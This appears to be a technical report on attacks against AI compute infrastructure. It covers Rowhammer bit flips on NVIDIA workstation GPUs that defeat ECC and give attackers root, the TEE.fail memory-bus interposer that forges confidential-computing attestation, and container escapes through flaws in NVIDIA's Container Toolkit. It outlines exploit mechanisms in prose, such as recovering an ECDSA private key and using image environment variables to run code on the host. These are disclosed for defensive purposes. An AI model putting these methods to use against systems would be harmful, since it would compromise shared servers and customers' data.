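GPUBreach depends on two separate weaknesses, one in the memory chips and one in the driver. The driver flaws were present in every version the researchers checked, from 545 to 580. The flaws were also exploitable on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, where the researchers simulated the bit flip because they couldn't produce a real one. Any other method of taking over the GPU's page tables could presumably give an attacker root access by the same route until NVIDIA makes the driver check its input.

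The attacker also has to learn certain kernel addresses through a separate side channel, and the card must support unified memory, which moves data automatically between host and GPU. Some virtual GPU configurations turn unified memory off. After the researchers reported GPUBreach in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing security notice on Rowhammer.

### How GPUThor found thousands of times more flips

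The first four GPU attacks found few bit flips compared with attacks on ordinary computer memory. Blacksmith, the best of the attacks on ordinary memory, reached 550,000 flips per gigabyte on DDR4 by activating the aggressor rows far more often than the decoys, whereas the GPU attacks had activated all rows about equally. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) identified two obstacles and overcame both.

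First, the GPU merges requests. If one group of threads requests the same row several times, the memory controller may activate the row only once, so the extra requests are wasted. The researchers found that requests from different groups of threads stay separate if they are for different parts of the row.

Second, Lin and colleagues found that TRR on these cards probably acts only about once every 72 intervals between refresh commands. Earlier researchers had assumed that it could act at every refresh command, so they packed decoys into every interval. An attacker can instead hit the aggressor repeatedly for several intervals and then fill an interval with decoys. The aggressor then gets up to 110,000 activations per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as in GPUHammer.

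| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | What the attacker gains | Works with the IOMMU on? | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruins a neighbour's model | Doesn't involve host memory | No |
| GeForge | 18 | GPU memory, then the host | GPU memory only | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | GPU memory, then the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | GPU memory, then the host | GPU memory only | No |
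| GPUThor | 114,488 | GPU memory, then the host | Yes | Yes, after days of preparation |

The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times more flips partly reflects a difference in hardware, because it compares GPUThor on an RTX A5000 with GPUHammer on the less vulnerable A6000. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same A5000, GPUThor found 143 times as many flips. On the same A6000, it found 2,602 times as many (57,247 against 22).

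The extra flips make an attack on a page table faster, because most of its time is spent searching for a flip in the right position. On the A6000 with ECC off, the search took 20.4 hours with GPUHammer's method and about 20 seconds with GPUThor's. The whole attack, from mapping the memory to becoming root, fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. On the A5000, it fell from 6.9 minutes to 0.6 minutes.

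An operator has some chance of noticing an attack that takes most of a day, and an attacker with a short rental might not have time to finish it, whereas a one-minute attack can run within almost any job.

### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA published a security notice recommending turning on ECC. This was reasonable advice at the time, since ECC stopped all four earlier attacks.

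The scheme on these cards adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. Its value depends on the data, and the scheme is designed so that any two valid combinations of data and check byte differ in at least four bits. That explains how it handles different numbers of flips:

- **One flip.** The stored bits are one step from the correct combination and at least three from any other. The hardware restores the correct one, and the program continues.
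- **Two flips.** The stored bits can be equally close to several valid combinations. The hardware detects an error but has no way to choose the right correction, so the GPU shuts down and needs a reset.
- **Three flips.** The stored bits may now be only one step from a wrong combination. The hardware then "corrects" a fourth bit, counts the event as a successful repair and passes the wrong data to the program.

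ECC therefore protects memory only while flips are too rare to fall in the same 16 bytes. A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million such blocks. GPUHammer found two flips per bank, so the chance of both landing in one block was about 1 in 8.4 million. GPUThor found 14,311 flips per bank, which can form about 102 million pairs. If flips fall at random, about 12 blocks per bank should contain two flips (102 million divided by 8.4 million). GPUThor found an average of 13. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, which is why ECC could go from apparently sufficient to inadequate in about a year.

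Across four cards with ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. The researchers rented that card from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on.

### Crashing the GPU

The simplest way to exploit double flips is to crash the card repeatedly. Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks on their own A6000 with ECC on, for about a day each, and caused 94 uncorrectable errors, or one crash every 1.02 hours. On the cards they tested, each crash stops every program on the GPU, including those of other tenants.

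An earlier study of cloud GPUs found that restoring a machine takes about 0.3 hours. Each cycle of attack and repair then lasts 1.32 hours, and the card is unavailable for 0.3 of them:

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) = 22.7%

That is about five and a half hours a day. For the A5000, the researchers estimate one crash every 20 minutes, which by the same calculation would put the card out of service almost half the time. Both figures assume that the attacker regains access to the card immediately after every reset. An operator who noticed that one customer's jobs kept preceding the crashes could stop the attack.

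Repeated crashes can also make a healthy card look defective. After each uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the affected row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The ninth error in a bank sets a flag that qualifies the card for return to the manufacturer. The researchers triggered this flag within 18 hours, and they warn that dishonest owners could use the attack to get free replacements.

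### Becoming root with ECC on

ECC doesn't prevent an attacker from becoming root either, although it makes the attack much slower. Triple flips are more dangerous here because the GPU keeps running with a corrupted page table. The researchers found one usable triple flip on the A6000 with ECC on. They used it to repeat GPUBreach and become root, even with the IOMMU on.

A double flip is harder to use because it crashes the card, but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error, and programs can still use the corrupted data during that time. The researchers prepared everything beforehand so that the last steps took less than one millisecond. Their process had root access on the host by the time the GPU stopped, and it kept that access after the crash. This version works only with the IOMMU off, because the GPUBreach method takes longer than 10 milliseconds. Of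 the 94 double flips, 26 were in a usable position.

Preparation took about four days. The attacker has to find the two or three weak bits in a block one at a time, since flipping two together would crash the GPU and cause it to replace the row. The final stage took less than two minutes. The researchers had the card to themselves, which made its memory layout predictable. The attack would probably be harder on a busy shared card.

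An operator with an A6000 should therefore turn on both ECC and the IOMMU. Of the attacks described here, only the one using a triple flip would then still give an attacker root. This protection is limited, though, because the researchers found their triple flip after searching four of the card's 384 banks.

### Which cards are affected

GPUThor flipped bits on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. All four have GDDR6 memory and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. The researchers found no flips on:

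- the A30, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM)
- the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X
- newer GDDR6 cards from the Ada generation, including the L4 and L40
- two other Ampere cards, the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080.

GPUHammer had already failed to flip bits on an A100, and Hu and colleagues found no flips on eight Ada workstation cards. The largest AI models generally run on cards with HBM, so none of these experiments shows that an attacker can flip bits on the hardware that trains them. The cards at risk are mostly in workstations, university clusters and cheaper cloud services.

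However, finding no flips doesn't prove that a card is safe. Lin and colleagues tested only 1 GB of memory on each of the additional cards, using patterns designed around the TRR in Ampere cards. Other cards may use a different version of TRR that needs a different pattern. The A4000 and A5000 would have looked much safer a year earlier. NVIDIA's notice lists Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as possibly affected.

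Newer hardware would also limit some of the damage. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program it hits, which makes it harder for one tenant to crash everyone else's work. HBM3 and GDDR7 chips have built-in error correction. Neither change rules out triple flips, and researchers have defeated similar on-chip correction in DDR5, the current memory for ordinary computers.

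### Defences and their costs

The Toronto group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA and the major cloud companies on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked the group to keep it confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to issue a security notice. NVIDIA's earlier advice to turn on ECC is still worth following, since ECC lengthens the attack from one minute to days. However, some cloud providers leave ECC off because it takes up memory and slows programs down.

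ECC can also warn operators of an attack, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the GPU records a triple flip as a successful correction.

Changes to the driver could prevent several of these attacks without new hardware. NVIDIA could keep page tables permanently separate from users' data, so that attackers could no longer hammer the rows next to them. It could also place page tables at random, which would make it harder for an attacker to get one onto a weak bit. Restricting small pages would raise the memory needed for GPUBreach beyond what most cards have, but it could make some transfers between host and GPU up to 256 times slower. Checking every message from the GPU would block the attack on the host that works even with the IOMMU on. This last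 change seems the most worthwhile, because it would protect the host even if an attacker took over the GPU by some other means.

Stopping the flips themselves requires changes to the memory or its controller. One option is refresh management, in which the controller gives the memory extra time for refreshes when a bank is unusually busy. The GDDR6 standard already includes it, and Lin and colleagues suggest that it may be one reason they found no flips on GDDR6X. A more thorough option is to count the activations of every row, which removes the short list that decoys can fill. Chip designers could also add a cryptographic check to page tables, which would detect a corrupted entry before the GPU used it.

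Stronger error correction is also possible. Chipkill, which IBM described in 1997 for server memory, copes with several simultaneous flips better than the present scheme, but would take more memory and bandwidth. Researchers developed most of these hardware defences for ordinary processors, and according to Lin and colleagues nobody has yet measured their overhead on a GPU. Owners can't add them to existing cards, because the defences require new chips.

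## Confidential computing on GPUs and the TEE.fail attack

The most serious Rowhammer attacks on GPUs give the attacker root on the host, which lets them read other customers' data in its memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features designed to keep a customer's data secret from anyone who controls the host, including an attacker with root or the company that owns it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail* how they defeated it with a device costing less than $1,000. They disclosed the attack in October 2025. It targets the host's processor, but it also defeated NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, which relies on that processor.

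### What confidential computing promises

Cloud customers can encrypt their data on disk and on the network, but a program still has to work on readable data. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out that a cloud provider can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent the provider from reading this data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as separating who runs the chip (the cloud provider) from who secures it (the chipmaker) and who controls the data (the customer).

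A remote customer can't see whether the protection is on, so the hardware also provides attestation, a signed report of what software and configuration is running. If the report is genuine and the software is what the customer expects, the customer can send data to a machine whose operator they don't trust. For example, an AI company could rent GPUs without revealing its model's weights to the provider. Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that the machine will stay available, because the operator can always switch it off.

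### From a confidential virtual machine to the release of keys

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation. Using it involves several steps, and the customer should not send any secret data until the last one.

Confidential computing on GPUs starts on the host's processor, where the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine. Intel protects these machines with TDX, and AMD with SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each machine's data with a separate temporary key before sending it to the memory chips. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its memory.

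The operator then assigns a GPU to the virtual machine and restarts the card in confidential mode. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the next steps from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source drivers and their own experiments. Security processors on the card check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The card sets aside a protected region of its memory, and a firewall stops the host from reading this region or most of the card's control registers.

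Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the card agree on a secret using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which prevents an eavesdropper from working out the secret even if they see every message. The driver and firmware then use the secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts data with one of the shared keys and places it in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary host memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its protected region, and results return the same way. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that the encryption method, AES-GCM, mixes a different number into every message, so the same data looks different each time it is sent. Each message also carries a tag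 that exposes tampering, and both sides count messages so that an attacker can't replay an old one.

The virtual machine must also verify the GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each card during manufacture. This key certifies a second key, which signs a report containing 64 measurements of the card's firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the card's certificates and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes. The driver accepts no work until this software, or the user, marks the GPU as ready.

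The customer also needs proof about the processor. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a remote service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's report on the virtual machine. If both pass, the customer releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. Anyone who can forge these reports can therefore receive the secrets without attacking a protected machine.

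In this design, each GPU belongs to a single virtual machine. Confidential mode therefore also prevents other tenants from sharing the card, where they could read data left in memory or mount Rowhammer attacks.

### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper. The two differ mainly in the links between GPUs, and one Blackwell card also treats its memory differently.

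| Where the data is | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's memory on the host | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link between host and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Not applicable (one GPU per virtual machine) |
| GPU's own memory | Not encrypted | Not encrypted, on the best evidence | Encrypted |

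Sources differ on whether the B200 and B300 encrypt data in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stays encrypted there. Verma and Drean (2026) say in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds readable data on both generations.

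NVIDIA's documentation supports Verma and Drean. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but does not state this about the B200. Asad and Grunseid's detailed list of encrypted boundaries includes the PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink, but not GPU memory.

The difference is probably due to where the memory sits. HBM is in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it carries a high risk of destroying the chip. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on its circuit board, where the wiring is easier to reach.

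On Hopper, a customer who needs several GPUs has to take all eight in the server, and the traffic between them crosses NVLink unencrypted. An answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that the equipment to decode NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. This offers limited reassurance, since people made a similar argument about the cost of tapping server memory before TEE.fail.

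Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed, but software support came after the chips. The August 2025 release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user later reported in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that encryption was working across eight B200s with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a protected domain for the company's next generation of hardware that covers a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

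### What outside researchers could verify

Customers must take much of this on trust because most of NVIDIA's system is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested how much an outsider could confirm on one H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors.

The researchers confirmed that the firewall works, at least for reads. They tried to read every control register from the host, about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 returned a value. The researchers couldn't determine whether those 1,042 are harmless, because NVIDIA doesn't publish what those registers do.

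They also identified six paths for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for management commands, they decoded 1,588 types of command and found that the card and driver encrypt the contents but leave most of the surrounding information readable. A hostile host could see which commands were in progress. It could also alter the pointers that mark the next command to read or write, to reorder, repeat or drop commands.

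On a second path, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size. The paths for handling memory faults, moving pages automatically and erasing memory also left some pointers or completion signals unprotected. The weakness in erasing may matter most, since a forged completion signal could presumably make the driver treat memory as erased when it isn't. None of these findings involved reading a customer's prompts or weights. Gu and colleagues reported them all to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the surrounding information too.

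The sixth path carries the work of ordinary AI programs, which run on CUDA. The researchers marked its secrecy and integrity as unknown because the CUDA software is closed source. Customers therefore still depend on NVIDIA's assurances for the path that matters most to them. The study also doesn't cover several GPUs working together, which the test machine didn't support.

### The performance cost in 2026

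Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. The slowdown comes from communication, so it depends heavily on how often a program sends something to the GPU.

In confidential mode, the host has to send an encrypted command each time it starts a GPU kernel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command on a B200 in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. They also built a test program that imitates a language model producing a token, which takes about 181 commands. Each simulated token took 2.6 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.4 in confidential mode. But programmers can record the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and replay it with a single command. With a graph, each token took 2.50 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 2.59 in confidential mode, a slowdown of 4%.

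This explains why published figures for the same generation of hardware differ so much. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of about 1% to 3% for a well-configured service, against 30% to 40% with unmodified software. NVIDIA measured throughput 1.0% to 7.5% lower on B300s, using software it had helped to adapt. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs all its models in confidential mode, found that the time between tokens rose by as little as 1% with adapted software. With unadapted vLLM, it rose by about 30% under heavy load and by more than 100% when few users were active.

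One cause of the slowdown is a small transfer after each token, which sends the GPU's chosen token to the host. Normally the host requests this data and continues preparing the next step, but in confidential mode the request can block until the data arrives, leaving the GPU idle. The adapted programs use a separate worker to wait for the data.

The overhead is higher for training. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 10% to 13% on eight B200s, while Verma and Drean measured 18% to 32% on H200s and B300s. The models and software differed, so neither range applies to training in general. Verma and Drean's highest figures came from LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. A LoRA step involves less arithmetic than a full training step but nearly as much coordination, so the overhead is a larger share of the total.

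The two teams also disagree about why training slows down. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found almost the same delay per exchange on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption is probably not the main reason. They suspect a fixed setup delay in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

### How TEE.fail listens to memory

TEE.fail attacks the host's memory, where the processor keeps the confidential virtual machine's encrypted data. The attacker inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. The board passes the signals on unchanged and copies them to a logic analyser, which records them.

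Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts, including outdated analysers not designed for this job. Their attack was the first of its kind on DDR5 server memory.

The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which an operator already has. The interposer taps only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least 16 DDR5 channels for TDX to run. The researchers worked out how Intel's processors assign addresses to modules, then changed the host's kernel so that the data they wanted passed through the module they were monitoring. They also repeatedly cleared the processor's caches, because data that stays in a cache never crosses the memory bus.

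They could record only encrypted data this way. The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. Intel's servers use AES-XTS, which combines the secret key with the memory address but nothing that changes over time. If a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again to the same address, the first and third ciphertexts are identical. An eavesdropper can't decrypt either one, but knows that the value has returned. If they learn what a ciphertext stands for, they can recognise that value whenever it reappears at that address.

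NVIDIA's encryption between host and GPU avoids this by using a new number for each message. Intel's older TEE for personal computers also varied its encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 MB. Intel dropped this variation on servers to protect up to 1 TB, because varying the encryption requires tracking a changing value for every block of memory, which adds a lot of overhead at that scale.

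### From repeated values to a signing key

TEE.fail mainly targeted a private key that Intel's attestation depends on. A small Intel-signed program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, runs inside the processor's protected area and holds this key, which Intel has certified for that machine. The key is used to certify other keys, which sign the attestation reports.

The program is vulnerable when it signs something. For each signature, it picks a new secret number *k* and multiplies a known point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the code first prepares a table of multiples of the point, then uses a few bits of *k* at a time to choose an entry. With four bits, for example, there are 16 possible entries.

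The researchers built a dictionary of the table entries' ciphertexts. Each time the program fetched an entry, they matched its ciphertext against the dictionary and learned the next few bits of *k*. Programmers often write such code to run in the same time whatever the secret is. That blocks timing attacks but not this one, because the values in memory still differ.

Knowing *k* is enough to calculate the private key. In the usual signature scheme, ECDSA, a signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, related by

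*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is a public fingerprint of the message and *d* is the private key. (The arithmetic is modular, meaning that numbers wrap around at a fixed limit.) Rearranging gives

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

Everything on the right is now known. A single signature was therefore enough to recover the key.

The researchers' machine was fully patched, and Intel's checks gave it the best status, "UpToDate". With the key they extracted from it, they could sign reports falsely describing any software as running inside Intel's protection. Someone who extracts one key can also use it to forge reports on other computers, including ones with no protection at all.

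AMD's processors were also vulnerable. The company's newest server chips can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, a feature added after earlier attacks used software to watch for repeated ciphertexts. The feature doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

Protecting the attestation keys better would not fully solve the problem either. The researchers took a secret directly from a running application, a node of the Secret blockchain network, without using Intel's attestation key. That secret gave them the master key that protects all the network's confidential data.

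### A borrowed GPU report

TEE.fail doesn't break NVIDIA's chip or extract a key from it. It exploits the way the two reports fit together.

A GPU's report proves that a genuine NVIDIA card somewhere is in confidential mode, but the customer also needs to know that this card will process their data. They rely on the software in the confidential virtual machine for that, because it sets up the encrypted connection to its own GPU and passes on the report. They rely on the processor's report to confirm that this software is unmodified.

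An attacker who can forge the processor's report can also pass off a valid GPU report from a different computer as their own. Chuang and colleagues did this against dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers in confidential virtual machines. Two applications, one for hosting notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running with no TEE protection. A user who trusted the result would have sent their code or prompts to a machine whose operator could read them.

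NVIDIA's GPUs would remain exposed to this attack even if the company fixed every flaw in its own firmware, because the weakness is in another company's processor. The Security Level 5 standard, a proposal for defending AI systems against the most capable attackers, includes requirements for accelerators that don't rely on the CPU.

Two related attacks on systems with older DDR4 memory also became public in 2025. WireTap used a passive interposer to build a dictionary of ciphertexts, a method that TEE.fail later extended to DDR5. Battering RAM used an active interposer that maps several memory addresses to the same physical location, so the attacker can access protected data through an address they control.

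### Testing the vendors' reply

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks like this one are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

Two months before TEE.fail was disclosed, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in an NVIDIA paper that one of the main goals was to stop interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. They exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect host memory, and neither company guarantees protection against interposers. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper would have expected protection against a device like the TEE.fail interposer.

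The vendors' reply is most convincing for an organisation that runs servers in its own building. Only its own staff and contractors can open those servers, and it can control their access with locks and cameras. Confidential computing still protects it against an intruder who takes over the host remotely. The organisation can also keep a list of its own processors and reject reports from any others, so a key stolen elsewhere would be useless against it.

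For machines rented from a large cloud company, the reply is only partly satisfactory. An attacker would have to control the host's software, get into a guarded data centre, open the right server and install an interposer. Few outsiders could do that, but an employee might. With confidential computing, the customer therefore has to trust only the company's physical security rather than its whole operation. This is an improvement, but it falls short of the usual promise that the operator can't see the data.

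The customer must also be sure that the machine is in that data centre, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show its location. A dishonest reseller could claim to use a secure site but run the work at an unsecured one and forge the report. After TEE.fail, attestation is weak evidence of security for a smaller provider whose premises nobody has inspected.

The reply fails when the site's operator is hostile. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own hardware as long as it passes attestation, so the protection has to work against the operator, who has unlimited time alone with the machine. One of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke, BuilderNet, handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month, and they showed that a malicious operator could profit by trading ahead of its users. A company takes a similar risk if it sends encrypted model weights to servers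 on the premises of a customer it doesn't trust.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that these weaknesses were visible beforehand. Its author had warned in a November 2024 talk that the location of a TEE matters. According to the post, what changed in 2025 was that somebody built the attack hardware.

### Checks on location and a new attack without hardware

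Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, the usual way of repairing a chip after sale. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also concludes that a fix requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

Current defences therefore try to establish where a machine is and who looks after it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse particular machines. A stricter option is to release secrets only to processors on an allowlist, each known to be in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are already adopting such checks.

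All of these measures would stop an outsider who presents a forged report from an unknown computer, but not an insider who taps a machine on the approved list. They also require some of the trust in operators that confidential computing was meant to remove.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that uses software alone, with no interposer, to extract the root seed from which the processor derives its attestation keys. Because those keys also depend on the firmware version, an attacker with the seed could presumably sign a report claiming that an outdated machine is fully patched. The makers' argument about physical attacks doesn't apply to this attack. A firmware update might fix the vulnerability, but seeds that had already been extracted would remain compromised.

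## Escaping a GPU container: the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaws

Since September 2024, NVIDIA has disclosed a series of flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. The worst of them let a container image gain root on a shared GPU server while the container was still starting. The attacker didn't need to attack the hardware or have an account on the host, only to get the image run there.

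### What a container needs before it can use a GPU

Programs on Linux reach a GPU through device files, which look like ordinary files but pass requests to the driver. *Container NVIDIA GPU* by ssup2 lists one device file for each of a host's four GPUs, plus shared files for controlling the driver and managing memory. An ordinary container can't use any of them because its file system doesn't include them and its control group blocks access to them.

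The container also needs NVIDIA's driver libraries, which turn a program's CUDA calls into requests to the driver. These libraries have to match the host's driver version, which the person building the image usually can't know. They therefore have to come from the host when the container starts.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the toolkit supplies both the device files and the libraries through a thin wrapper around runc, the program that normally creates containers. The wrapper adds a hook to the container's configuration. This hook is a program that runs after runc has created the container but before anything inside it starts. It looks up which GPUs the container should get and mounts the device files and libraries, which makes them appear inside the container's file system.

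A container can't do this for itself because it lacks the necessary access, so the hook runs on the host with high privileges. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found two dangers in this arrangement. The hook runs before some of the container's restrictions are in force, and it works on files from the image, which a stranger may have built.

Many Kubernetes administrators install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which also manages the driver and the device plugin that reports each machine's GPUs to Kubernetes. Fixing a flaw in the toolkit therefore usually requires updating the Operator as well.

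### CVE-2024-0132 and the incomplete fix

Wiz found the first critical flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in a feature that made images more portable. Some images carry CUDA compatibility libraries, which let a program written for a newer version of CUDA run on an older driver. The toolkit looked for these libraries in one folder of the image and mounted them in another, where programs would find them. The host did this mounting, even though both folders were inside the container.

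The toolkit checked all the paths first and then mounted the files one at a time. An attacker could design an image so that the first mount changed the folder that the second file came from. A path that had led to an ordinary file during the check then led outside the container, and the toolkit mounted the host's whole file system inside the container. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race, because something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

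The container could read the host's files this way but not change them. That restriction didn't cover sockets, which programs use to communicate with services on the same machine. Wiz used Docker's socket to start a second container with full privileges, which gave Wiz control of the host.

NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024. According to its *Release Notes* for the toolkit, the new version skipped folders and symbolic links (files that point to another location) when it mounted libraries. However, the check and the use were still separate steps. *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, from the security company Trend Micro, reports that a specially made container could still reach the host's files. Wiz credits NVIDIA's own security team with noticing the problem, and Wiz withheld the technical details until NVIDIA had a second fix.

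NVIDIA published the remaining flaw as CVE-2025-23359 in February 2025. By then, administrators who had installed the first fix immediately had been exposed for more than four months without knowing it. The new fix stops the toolkit from mounting the compatibility libraries by default, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). Administrators can re-enable the mounting, but Trend Micro warns that this also brings back the flaw.

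### How a setting in an image reached the host

Turning the feature off broke some images, and the toolkit's next version, 1.17.5, restored it by running a new hook, enable-cuda-compat, instead of mounting the libraries. This hook was the source of CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes.

An image can define environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start, such as a language or the location of a folder. These variables are meant for programs inside the container, but the toolkit's new hook was a createContainer hook, a type that also inherits them unless its developers prevent this. The older prestart hook had run in a clean environment.

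The hook, a privileged program on the host, therefore started with environment variables chosen by whoever built the image. Linux has a standard environment variable that makes a program load an extra library before it runs its own code. The hook also started in the container's file system, so that library could be a file in the image. The hook loaded the attacker's code and ran it as root on the host.

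This attack is simpler than the earlier one because it doesn't depend on changing files at the right moment. Wiz needed only a three-line build file and a small library. Its researchers Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 through the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 15 July.

The bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces in full, also covers CVE-2025-23267. Researchers at Huawei Cloud found this flaw in another of the toolkit's hooks. It scores 8.5, and an attacker could exploit it with a malicious image to tamper with data or disrupt the service.

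CVE-2025-23266 also affected some administrators who had chosen a safer configuration, the Container Device Interface (CDI). CDI is a newer way to add a GPU to a container, in which a file lists what the container needs and the container software makes the changes itself. CDI avoided the code behind the first two flaws, but toolkits older than 1.17.5 were vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266 only in CDI mode, presumably because CDI files can also call hooks.

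### Flaws disclosed in 2026

NVIDIA made CDI the default in version 1.18.0, but another critical part of the toolkit's work still had a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. CVE-2026-24260, published on 1 July 2026, could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* scores it 8.5 and rates the attack as highly complex. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards, so administrators have to install the update.

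Two further bugs weakened the separation between containers, but NVIDIA's notes list no CVE number for either. Toolkit 1.18.2 fixed a bug that gave a container access to every GPU on the machine when it was configured to have none. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the GPU Operator describe a 2026 fault in the device plugin that gave GPU containers access to all of a machine's high-speed network devices, including ones not intended for them. NVIDIA describes this fault as disrupting jobs, but it could also matter for security on a shared machine.

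### Affected and fixed versions

The versions below come from NVIDIA's bulletins and release notes, MITRE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), BeyondMachines' *Nvidia reports critical flaw in Container Toolkit allowing attackers to escape containers*, Red Hat, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026).

| Flaw | CVSS score | Toolkit versions affected | Toolkit fix | GPU Operator versions affected | GPU Operator fix |
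|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incomplete | Up to 24.6.1 | 24.6.2, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Those with an affected toolkit | 25.3.0 at the latest |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Up to 26.3.1 | 26.3.2 |

Sources disagree about which GPU Operator version fixes CVE-2025-23266. NVIDIA's bulletin gives 25.3.1, which includes the repaired toolkit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives 25.3.2, and Wiz lists 25.3.1 as still affected. NVIDIA's release notes mention the flaw only under 25.3.2, citing fixes in the toolkit "and related components". Version 25.3.2 or later is therefore the safer choice.

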